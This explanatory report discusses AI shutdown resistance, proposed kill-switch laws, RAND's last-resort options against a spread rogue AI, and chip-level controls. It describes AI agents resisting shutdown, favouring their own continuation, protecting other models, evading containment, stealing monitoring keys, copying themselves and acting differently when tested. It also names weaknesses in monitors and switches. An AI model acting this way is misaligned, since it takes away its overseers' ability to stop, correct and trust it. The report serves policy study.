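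These rates are far below Palisade's 88% to 95%, but models have not necessarily become more obedient. The tests differ in design and mostly cover different models, and the newer one specifies who the operator is and how models should respond. The gap fits Google DeepMind's explanation, since the clearest instructions again produced the lowest rates.

#### Related tests in 2026

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) examined related behaviour by giving ten models realistic office-style computing tasks that offered a useful, usually forbidden shortcut. Some shortcuts involved shutdown controls, while others involved money, accounts or hidden notes, so the results don't measure how often models resist shutdown. Models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of those cases. Blocking the permitted way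 to finish the task raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the model that success was critical had no comparable effect.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 23 models for a preference they might not report. Each model judged the same software upgrade twice, once as the system facing replacement and once as the proposed successor. Most models based their judgement on their role rather than the upgrade's merits in more than 40% of scenarios. The bias weakened when the researchers described the successor as a continuation of the same model. The results suggest that models favour the role they have been given, which could make their advice about their own replacement unreliable. However, the test asked only for judgements and did not involve a shutdown.

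A model might also protect other models. Fortune (2026) describes research at the University of California in which models acted to preserve one another, possibly because they had learned from human writing that people protect those they care about. This would be a problem for a developer that relies on one AI system to monitor another and shut it down.

### Resisting in a test and defeating a real shutdown

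None of the tested agents had to be many, mobile or self-sufficient to resist shutdown, and none of the tests caused real harm, even at the lowest of the four levels of danger. The tests measure what models tend to do when a request to stop reaches them, not whether a model could defeat a determined attempt to shut it down.

Perez points out that a model's refusal has an effect only if the harness carries out some further action, and the operator can stop the harness without the model's cooperation. In Biyani and colleagues' benchmark tests, the software never executed the commands the models wrote. A model's 11.7% rate of non-compliance in such tests therefore doesn't measure its chance of continuing to run when its provider turns off the servers.

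Perez also writes that resistance to being stopped moved beyond the laboratory with the attack on Hugging Face. The agents did repeatedly get around the barriers meant to contain them, but the claim fits shutdown itself less well, since they stopped when OpenAI ended their runs.

A model's willingness to stop matters more when the operator needs its cooperation. For example, an agent moving a bank's records may have to finish or reverse the current step before the operator can safely cut it off. Willingness to stop also matters more when the agent can reach the controls or has already copied itself to machines the operator doesn't know about.

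The tests also leave out resistance that happens before the shutdown request. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would get a perfect score. They tested only tasks that somebody had given the model, so the results provide little evidence about a system with harmful goals of its own. Such a system might comply with every test and resist only when it expected to succeed. External judges found the SWE-chat tests about as hard to tell apart from ordinary use as real transcripts. This reduces the problem for models that behave differently when they notice a test, but doesn't solve it for a more capable model that notices what the judges miss.

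Perez concludes that shutdown must depend on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or get around. The provider's power to end a hosted model's processes should be such a control, but the provider has to keep it out of agents' reach. In July, OpenAI failed to keep the keys to its own security monitoring tool out of agents' reach.

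## Kill-switch laws: the AI Kill Switch Act and California's order

A company that hosts a model can already end the model's processes, but no US federal law requires the company to keep that ability. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would add this requirement. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

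### Which companies and models the Act covers

The Act covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

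The first threshold is in dollars, so the amount of computing needed to reach it depends on the price. If an hour on one AI chip costs $2, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or roughly 23,000 chips running for 90 days. If the price fell to $1, a developer could use twice as much computing before the Act applied. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have to update the definitions within 90 days of the Act becoming law and every year after, so it could correct for falling prices.

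The revenue test is harder to interpret, because it refers to revenue from "such technology" in the previous year. If that means one particular model, a company whose only covered model was new would be exempt in the year of release, when people know least about how the model behaves. Claude Fable 5, for example, came out in June 2026 and had earned nothing in 2025. The Next Web reads the test more broadly, as covering firms that earn $500 million a year from AI. The sponsors probably want that reading, but the wording could be disputed in court.

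### What a company would have to be able to do

DHS would write rules requiring each covered company to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop inference, which means running the model to produce output
- end users' access to the model
- suspend any account, user or pattern of use that the company or DHS identifies as a risk
- shut the system down

Throttling, or slowing a model down, is instead in a second list, of measures that DHS must consider when it writes the rules. DHS could make these measures compulsory or leave them out. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), an announcement by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, nevertheless presents throttling as a required ability. The second list also includes disabling a single capability and moving dependent services to a backup system or an earlier model. That last measure resembles the proposal to keep weaker models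 ready as substitutes.

The Act does not explicitly require anyone to test the switch. DHS would verify a shutdown only after ordering one, and the shutdown standards it must publish within 180 days would be voluntary. DHS's rules might still require tests, since a company can hardly claim to maintain a shutdown ability it has never tested.

Another clause weakens the duty further by excusing violations caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company could find out in an emergency that its switch did not work, repair it a few weeks later and perhaps owe no fine.

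Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that six House members from both parties proposed a separate bill requiring independent security audits of the most powerful models, by auditors the Department of Commerce would accredit. Those audits might supply some of the missing checks if the auditors also tested the off switch.

The federal bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident to DHS, with no shorter deadline for urgent cases. That is slow for anything that spreads. In the earlier illustration, where each copy of a model attacks one target a day and succeeds 33% of the time, one copy would become about 70 in 15 days if nobody removed any. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, also allows 15 days for most incidents, but it requires a report within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious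 injury.

### When Homeland Security could order a shutdown

DHS could give an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Act defines four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
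- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

Only the second of the four triggers requires a minimum level of harm, so it is the only one that fits The Next Web's description of a high bar, "at least on paper". An office agent that loosened one of its own permission settings might meet the fourth trigger without hurting anybody, so DHS would have wide discretion over what counts.

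In another respect the power is narrow, because DHS could give an order only after finding that one of the four kinds of incident had already occurred. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill in the sponsors' announcement for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But the bill mentions credible risk only when describing the graduated measures that companies might have to be able to take.

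All four triggers also exclude red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave under controlled conditions, and "other structured testing". Neither the attack on Hugging Face nor the Claude Fable 5 jailbreak fits the triggers easily, though Lieu's office says the Act addresses both. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so OpenAI could argue that the exemption applied. DHS could reply that breaking into another company's servers was not controlled testing. The jailbreak does not clearly match any of the triggers, since Fable 5 did what its users asked.

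Before giving an order, the Secretary of Homeland Security would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident and could go as far as a full shutdown. The company would then have to preserve the weights and operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. DHS could check by audit or on-site inspection. The bill sets no deadline in hours for any of this, only "as soon as practicable".

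Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* stresses that the government would have no button of its own and no direct access to developers' servers.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order and 60 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court. Asking the Secretary to reconsider would not suspend the order. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically.

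Fines would reach $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for violations connected with an emergency order. The larger fine would be about 15 times the daily revenue of the smallest covered company, which takes in $500 million a year from the technology, but about 15% of the daily revenue of a company that takes in $50 billion a year. A court order would probably be a stronger threat to a company of that size, and the Act lets DHS ask the Attorney General to seek one.

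### The Senate bill and the Stop Rogue AI Act

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, proposed a simpler rule in the AI Emergency Button Act. Anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States would have to give it a kill switch. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), the companies, not the government, would decide when to use it. This avoids the danger of a politically motivated order, but it leaves the decision to companies that would lose money from a shutdown.

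On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single objection can stop. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. He said Congress should understand the technology before imposing such a broad requirement, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as another delay.

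The Stop Rogue AI Act addresses a different problem. Organisations often do not know what agents are running on their networks. The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards, to develop guidance for finding every agent, verifying who built and operates it, monitoring it and revoking its access. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), an announcement from the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, says federal agencies and contractors would have to apply these safeguards when buying and using agents. Common Dreams notes that the guidance would be voluntary for everyone else.

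| | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Emergency Button Act | Stop Rogue AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lieu and Moran (House) | Kennedy (Senate) | Gottheimer and Lawler (House) |
| Main requirement | Large AI companies keep the ability to stop their models | Sellers of advanced models build in a kill switch | NIST writes standards for finding and controlling agents |
| Who decides to stop | The company, or DHS by order | The company | The organisation whose network the agent is using |
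| Progress by the end of September 2026 | Introduced 23 July and sent to committee | Fast-track passage blocked 16 September | Introduced 9 September |

The first two bills mainly concern deciding on a shutdown and carrying it out, while the third concerns the earlier steps of noticing an agent and working out whose it is. In July, OpenAI lost most of its time on those earlier steps and on the decision. Its agent entered Hugging Face from outside with stolen credentials, so it would not have been on a list of approved agents. But the third bill's monitoring and identity checks might have helped Hugging Face notice that someone other than the account holder was using the credentials.

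*Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 16 September that the chance for Congress to act before the November elections had essentially gone. By 29 September, bipartisan talks in the Senate had also stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could introduce a joint bill before the elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). This Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again. Lieu has called for Congress to pass his bill before that date.

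### California, the European Union and Britain

California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement two years before Lieu's bill. Senate Bill 1047, from 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to have the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" before they began training. A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and any modified versions, as long as the developer controlled them. Developers would also have had to write down in advance when they would use the switch and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with the law.

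The bill would also have required companies renting out very large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run a model. The AI Kill Switch Act has no such requirement, although a data centre's owner can stop a model even when its developer can't.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The 2026 replication experiment supports his argument, since the open-weight model that did best at copying itself was fairly small.

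On 18 September 2026, two days after Paul blocked Kennedy's bill, Newsom issued an executive order that relies on an expert panel. Such an order can direct state agencies and influence what the state buys, but a general duty on private developers, like the one he vetoed, would need a new statute.

The European Union requires a stop control based on how a system is used, not how much it cost to train. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. The people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". This requirement covers the whole working system and accounts for the danger of stopping halfway. But a general coding agent does not count as high-risk merely because it can hack.

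For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU has a power closer to the one Lieu wants for DHS. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This limits the model's supply but does not erase copies people have already downloaded.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, issued guidance in August 2026. An agency can update guidance much faster than a legislature can amend a law, which is useful when AI agents change every few months, but guidance carries no penalties of its own.

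### Three emergencies the Act might face

#### A hosted model

The Act best suits an emergency in which, for example, agents running on a popular hosted model empty their users' bank accounts and losses soon pass $100 million. In that case, one company controls the model, the damage meets the threshold, and DHS can order the company to stop.

The order would add little technical power. Anthropic could already withdraw Fable 5, and did so the day the government's order arrived. A legal duty matters more for a company that hesitates or, like OpenAI in August 2026, is still building a company-wide switch.

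DHS would also have to know which company to order. In the week before OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, nobody in Washington could have known to send the order to OpenAI.

#### An open-weight model on private machines

Suppose criminals download an open-weight model, remove its tendency to refuse, and run it as a group of hacking agents on computers they own or have broken into. The developer cannot end these processes. It could shut down any hosted version it sells, but that would affect only law-abiding customers. The Act would not cover the criminals either, because they do not offer a hosted service with $500 million in revenue.

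The model might not even be expensive enough. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per weight per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. If Alibaba trained Qwen3.6-27B on 40 trillion tokens, an assumed but plausible figure, the total would be:

6 × 27 billion × 40 trillion ≈ 6.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

A chip that performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second would need about 4.5 million hours for this. At $2 an hour, that costs $9 million, less than a tenth of the Act's threshold. DHS might also count the cost of experiments and of larger models that helped with the training, which would raise the total. Even so, the model that copied itself across four machines in Palisade's experiment could easily fall outside the law.

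Lieu seems to have been thinking mainly of hosted models. In an interview, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), he said the bill was urgent because advanced "closed-weight models" were already carrying out unauthorised hacks. This focus is reasonable for now, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's unpublished models, but it may not be for long. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the best models on average, though the gap differs between tasks and may have changed since. If it is still a matter of months, an ability that justified shutting down a hosted model would soon appear in open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released.

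The Act requires DHS to consider how developers release their weights when it updates the definitions. A strict rule could require covered companies to be able to stop every copy of a model, which would in effect forbid them to publish weights. A looser rule would apply only to copies they control, as SB 1047 did. Neither rule would affect weights people have already downloaded, and a US fine is a weak threat to a foreign developer with little US business.

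#### An agent that changes models

In the third emergency, the agent's harness runs on a rented server and sends its requests to a hosted model. When the provider cuts off access, the harness sends the same record of the task to another company's model, which continues the work. Programmers often set up this kind of fallback so that their software keeps working when one provider has an outage. The agent does not have to copy any weights or even understand that anyone tried to stop it.

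An order under the Act goes to "the covered entity at issue". If the harness moved to a second company, DHS might need to establish that a covered incident had occurred there too. If finding each new provider and issuing an order took six hours, an agent with accounts at five companies could keep running for 30 hours, compared with six if all five blocked it at the same time. If the harness then switched to an open-weight model, DHS would have no other company to order.

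One possible remedy is the Act's requirement that providers be able to suspend accounts and patterns of use that DHS identifies. DHS could describe the agent's behaviour to every large provider at once. The Act doesn't clearly give DHS the power to make a provider act on that description before an incident involving the provider's own model, but many providers would probably act voluntarily.

Stopping the harness would be more direct. The server's owner can shut the harness down, and the organisations it is attacking can revoke its credentials, whichever model it uses. The Stop Rogue AI Act is therefore better suited to this case.

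Commercial "kill switch" products for agents also usually work on this side. They sit between an agent and a customer's systems, and can revoke the agent's access or refuse its requests. This stops a registered agent that goes through the product, but not the model itself or an agent that reaches the same systems another way.

Some of the bill's supporters would have a commercial interest in its standards. Infoblox, which sells internet name and address management, says in Gottheimer's announcement that agent discovery should build on the existing domain name system. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, also supports the bill. Both companies may be right about the technology, but their statements are not independent evidence that the technology would find a hostile agent.

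### The case for a legal minimum

Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act argue that nothing currently guarantees that a developer can stop its own system. Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, says in the sponsors' announcement that Congress should confront this "before a crisis forces the question". OpenAI's experience in July supports his case. The company declared a family of models shut down, then found another version still running six days later.

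Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compares the requirement to brakes, which allow cars to go fast. He expects developers with good controls to win customers in riskier markets. If he is right, companies already have a commercial reason to build good controls, and the law would mainly affect those that neglect them.

Lieu's office also argues for a clear procedure, pointing out that the government had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models. The Act would define a trigger, require proportionality and provide an appeal with a time limit. A company that petitioned at the end of its 48 hours would have an answer within about a week of the order, whereas the export controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days.

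The announcement cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. Voters were supporting the general idea, and they may feel differently about the particular thresholds or about losing a service they use.

### False assurance, disruption and overreach

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the law could create "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies doing only what the government required when they might otherwise have competed to be safer. He also thought the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly enough to deal with a cyber intrusion, and far more likely to use it in the wrong way.

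His doubt about speed is well founded, given how long it took to identify OpenAI's agents. Whether the worry about a false baseline is justified depends on what the rules require. If companies had to demonstrate a working shutdown every few months, it would be hard for them to comply on paper alone, but the current text might let them comply with a written plan.

Thierer was less convincing about the incident itself, which he described as a system doing what somebody had directed it to do. METR's later investigation found agents writing that the attack was outside their task. The article, Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), also relays concerns that the bill is a "knee-jerk reaction" to that one event. The incident did bring the bill attention, but the copy on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

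Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* questions whether a switch would work, since clever models may resist it by copying themselves, hiding their motives or disabling it. In the sponsors' announcement, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute uses similar test results to argue for the bill. Both arguments are fair, because a switch works against such a model only if the model cannot reach it.

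Attackers could also target the switch itself. Someone who broke into a provider's shutdown system could cut off the model for every business that relied on it, or might try to forge an order from DHS. Some models obeyed fake requests in the shutdown tests, so companies would need a way to verify orders. The Act reduces this risk by leaving the controls with each company instead of creating one national switch, but it sets no security standard for those controls.

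Paul's objection about medicine and search engines applies better to Kennedy's broad rule than to the AI Kill Switch Act, which covers only large companies. But a model the Act covers may support thousands of other firms' products, and shutting it down would stop them all. The Act directs DHS to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules. Requiring tested backups would do more to reduce the disruption.

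The Trump administration would rather encourage innovation than add rules that slow AI development, according to the Turkish news report *ABD Senatosunda, "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*. Donald Trump has dismissed talk of AI getting out of control as a sick conspiracy and argued that slowing down would help China. Yet his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, so it is evidently willing to stop a model when it sees a threat.

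That episode makes Thierer's warning about misuse more plausible, because the government acted on a jailbreak that was probably harmless. It also supports writing the power into law, with conditions a court can enforce. The AI Kill Switch Act would do this only in part, because it would give DHS a new, limited power but leave the export controls unchanged. An administration that could not show a covered incident might still use those controls.

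## Shutting down an AI that has spread: RAND's study of last resorts

If a rogue AI has copied itself to machines in many countries, there may be no single company or government that can shut them all down. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines what the United States could still do at that point. Vermeer, who also led RAND's extinction report, told Vox (*How to kill a rogue AI*, 2026) that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without considering whether they would work.

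Vermeer assumes that the AI is spreading around the world and that the authorities consider it a likely, imminent and catastrophic threat to people and to the US government. Danger here means societal catastrophe or worse. He considers only measures that could reach the whole world and that the United States might take alone at short notice. He therefore leaves out local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres, though he expects them to be critical to any wider strategy.

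### A nuclear pulse from above the atmosphere

A nuclear warhead that explodes in space sends out an electromagnetic pulse, whose first and fastest part creates high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. At full strength the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, so a conductor one centimetre long would pick up:

50,000 volts per metre × 0.01 metres = 500 volts

That can be enough to destroy small electronic parts, and longer cables pick up more voltage. But a windowless building with metal walls reduces the field to a tenth of its strength, which would leave about 50 volts in the same conductor. Large data centres may well have this kind of shielding. Vermeer thinks nobody can find out how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

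A single pulse at full strength also covers a fairly small area. The warhead has to explode less than about 100 km up, and the field exceeds 75% of its maximum over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The world has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take:

150 million × 10% ÷ 100,000 = 150 detonations

These explosions could not all happen at once, because each one ionises the atmosphere, which needs an unknown time to recover before the next. The gaps might give the AI time to copy itself to places the attack had not yet reached.

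A slower part of the pulse can wreck power grids. People would lose electricity, communications and computers, which they would need to fight whatever was left of the AI. If the AI had shielded robots or good backups, the attack could weaken people more than it weakened the AI. The attack would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulse is probably not a viable option. If people knew where the AI was running, they could cut the power to those data centres, or even a whole region, with much less damage.

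### Three ways to shut down the internet

Shutting down the internet would be an attempt to stop the copies from spreading and coordinating. The internet has no central switch, but Vermeer considers attacks on three of its parts.

One way to shut down the internet is to disrupt its routing. The internet's separate networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach. The largest operators, called Tier 1 providers, form the backbone. If they all withdrew their announcements at the same time, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable.

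Another is the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as a website's address into the numbers that computers use. The system has 13 root servers at the top. Without them, computers would gradually lose the ability to look up names.

The last is the physical network. Networks connect to each other at buildings called exchange points, and undersea cables reportedly carry more than 99% of the traffic between continents. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic.

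| Target | What the United States would have to control | What could keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Routing (BGP) | Nearly all Tier 1 providers, most of which are probably based abroad | Routes through smaller and private networks |
| Names (DNS) | The 12 organisations that run the root servers, nine of them based in the United States | Stored copies of the directory, for about a day in most cases, and any program that already has the numerical addresses |
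| Physical links | Hundreds of sites, out of more than 1,500 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables | Satellites, private cables and connections within countries |

Vermeer considers DNS the easiest target, since the three foreign organisations are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But DNS exists mainly because people find names easier to remember than numbers, and a capable AI could store the numbers it needs.

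Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI. Machines that already had a copy would keep running it, and people would have to coordinate the search for those machines without the internet. The shutdown would also disrupt payments, public safety, traffic control, military operations and the control systems of factories and utilities. Vermeer expects massive economic harm but does not estimate its size.

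An internet shutdown would stall agents that rely on a remotely hosted model, like those that attacked Hugging Face, but the model's provider can stop them with far less disruption.

### Sending AI after AI

The remaining option is to release specialised AI that spreads from machine to machine as the rogue AI does. Vermeer describes two versions. "Digital vermin", an idea from his colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves onto computers and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

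Digital vermin and a hunter/killer AI would both need to be good at hacking. That seems achievable, since somebody would already have built a rogue AI with the same skill. Controlling them would be harder. Developers would want a kill switch in the digital vermin so they could remove them afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. Restrictions on a hunter/killer AI could make it too weak to beat a rogue AI that had none.

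The hunter would have an important advantage in computing power, because governments and companies could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to rely on hijacked machines.

This approach would damage infrastructure less than the other two, but it would still cause harm. Digital vermin would slow down the computers they occupied, including those in hospitals and banks, and a hunter could delete ordinary software that it mistook for the rogue AI. If people lost control of the hunter, they would face two rogue AIs.

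### How bad is the verdict?

Vermeer judges that specialised AI is more likely to work than the other options, but still highly speculative. He concludes that the existing tools may not work against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide. He therefore recommends planning with other countries before a crisis, looking for better tools and, above all, preventing the situation from arising.

He also suggests combining the options, starting with specialised AI, then shutting down the internet, and keeping the nuclear pulse as a last resort. The order matters because a hunter/killer AI needs the internet to reach its targets.

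The study is a preliminary analysis with no simulations or tests, and its assumptions make shutting down the AI especially hard. Vermeer assumes an AI that can survive without human maintainers, so he does not consider whether people could outlast it. He also excludes lengthy international cooperation. The first two internet options would be much easier if the Tier 1 providers, the root server operators and their governments had agreed on a plan beforehand.

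On the other hand, most of the obstacles he identifies don't require the AI to be self-sufficient. Shielded buildings, spare routes and stored addresses would protect an AI even if people still ran every power station it used. This is a serious problem for premise (3), the claim that people can switch AI off until it is many, mobile and self-sufficient.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Even if one of these tools worked, somebody would have to decide to use it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that tested how officials might approach such a decision. RAND ran the exercise, called Robot Insurgency, four times with different groups, for a total of 50 players. Seventeen were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. All of them played senior US national security officials and had two hours to advise the president.

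In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible.

In the second turn, a week later, investigators have confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. Nobody knows their goals, and they do not communicate.

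In the first turn, the players struggled to choose a response because the right one depended on who had attacked. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to move forces quickly to prevent further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that might include China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China while asking it for close cooperation.

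The players did identify some steps that made sense whoever the attacker was, such as isolating data centres that might have been compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications. But they did not know which systems were most vulnerable, or whether the government could shut down only those. Many of the robots might be imported, so officials would also have to work with foreign manufacturers. Some players wanted physical switches built into the machines, in case an attacker had taken over the software.

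Players learned the attacker's identity in the second turn, but this did not give them a good option. Many thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to agents that had spread so far. Their ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In the runs where players discussed the public's role, some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

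The researchers' scenario began after the agents had already spread, so the players' pessimism is little evidence of how likely such a crisis is. The difficulty of attribution is more realistic, as the delay in linking OpenAI's agents to the Hugging Face attack suggests. A government that suspected an act of war might have much less time to identify the source.

### Finding the machines beforehand

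The players wanted a plan and a list of what to unplug. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California non-profit, set out what a government would need. They concentrate on AI chips because officials have to know where the hardware is before they can inspect it or shut it down.

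The researchers rate how ready each measure is. They see no technological hurdles to tracking shipments of new chips, inspecting data centres or restricting chips at the data-centre level. Moving AI computing into a small number of registered data centres would, they think, take significant effort. Chips that verify their own location or enforce limits on their own use had the lowest rating in July 2025, which means they had no working prototypes. These ratings are preliminary estimates, and they cover the technology, not whether governments would agree to the measures.

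An emergency shutdown also requires finding out which machines the rogue AI is using. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing it through its internet address, but an address may lead only to a hijacked machine. If the AI is in a few known data centres, switching it off is technically fairly simple. If it has spread to personal computers, the researchers are unsure whether a shutdown is possible. They list shutting down parts of the power grid, pulse weapons and widespread cyberweapons as ideas for further research, which are similar to Vermeer's last resorts.

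Slowing the spread would be easier. Cloud providers, financial services and sites for online work could check that their customers are real people, and companies could look for security flaws before an AI does. The researchers also recommend circuit breakers in systems such as stock markets and power grids, which would stop a fault from spreading even if no one had found the AI.

### Chips that need a licence to run

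A chip could also be made to stop unless somebody regularly gave it permission to continue. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed such a scheme in 2024 in *Secure, Governable Chips*. A protected part of the chip would check for a valid licence, a digitally signed file with an expiry date. The authority issuing the licences would shut the chip down by refusing to issue a new one.

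This has an advantage over sending the chip a stop command. A rogue AI might block a command by cutting the chip's connection, but then the chip would not receive its next licence either.

How quickly the scheme works depends on how long each licence lasts. If chips renew at different times, a 30-day licence would have an average of 15 days left when the authority decided to stop renewing licences, and a one-day licence would have about 12 hours left. By comparison, making a new copy took less than an hour in Palisade's replication experiment. But shorter licences would also increase the damage from a technical failure. If the licensing service went down for a day, one-day licences would expire on every chip in the world that needed one.

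The authority would also have to know which licences to refuse. An AI on hijacked chips would keep running under the licences issued to the chips' honest owners. If nobody could tell which chips it had hijacked, the authority would have to let every licence expire, which would stop everyone else's work too.

### What existed by December 2026

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, introduced a hardware control for agents on 28 September 2026. According to NVIDIA (2026), its Sentry system runs on a separate processor, so the agent cannot alter it. Sentry sits on the agent's only path to its model and can cut the agent off within milliseconds if it breaks a rule. Stealing the keys to a monitoring tool, as OpenAI's agents did in July, should therefore be less useful.

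These are the manufacturer's claims. Sentry protects only organisations that install it. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) reports that it needs supported hardware. It would not affect a copy running on someone else's unprotected chips. Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* therefore calls it a safety net rather than a universal off switch.

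Nvidia has also built a way to locate chips, so the lowest readiness rating for that technology is out of date. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that the software measures how long messages take to travel between a chip and Nvidia's servers. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most about 1,000 km away. Its owner could delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but could not make the answer arrive faster than the signal can travel.

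The software was optional at first. eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations* reports that by early December 2026, Nvidia was requiring foreign companies that rent out AI chips to use it. Jacobs points out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software can report where a chip is but can't disable it.

The Chip Security Act, a US bill against smuggling, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that in early December the bill was close to passing as part of the annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association had called the tracking rules "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia had privately told him it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's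 *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

The bill could help officials find chips in an emergency, but its provisions are limited. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a writer with no legal training, notes that the March 2026 version allows "periodic" inspections, so owners could move chips beforehand if the dates are predictable. The bill also does not create a kill switch. Its text says that it may not be read as requiring one, according to *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of its supporters.

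### Abuse, hacking and chips already sold

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a kill switch built into every chip would be a single point of failure. It cites the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s designed to let the government read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it. Nvidia has a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government can disable, and China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned the company about possible backdoors.

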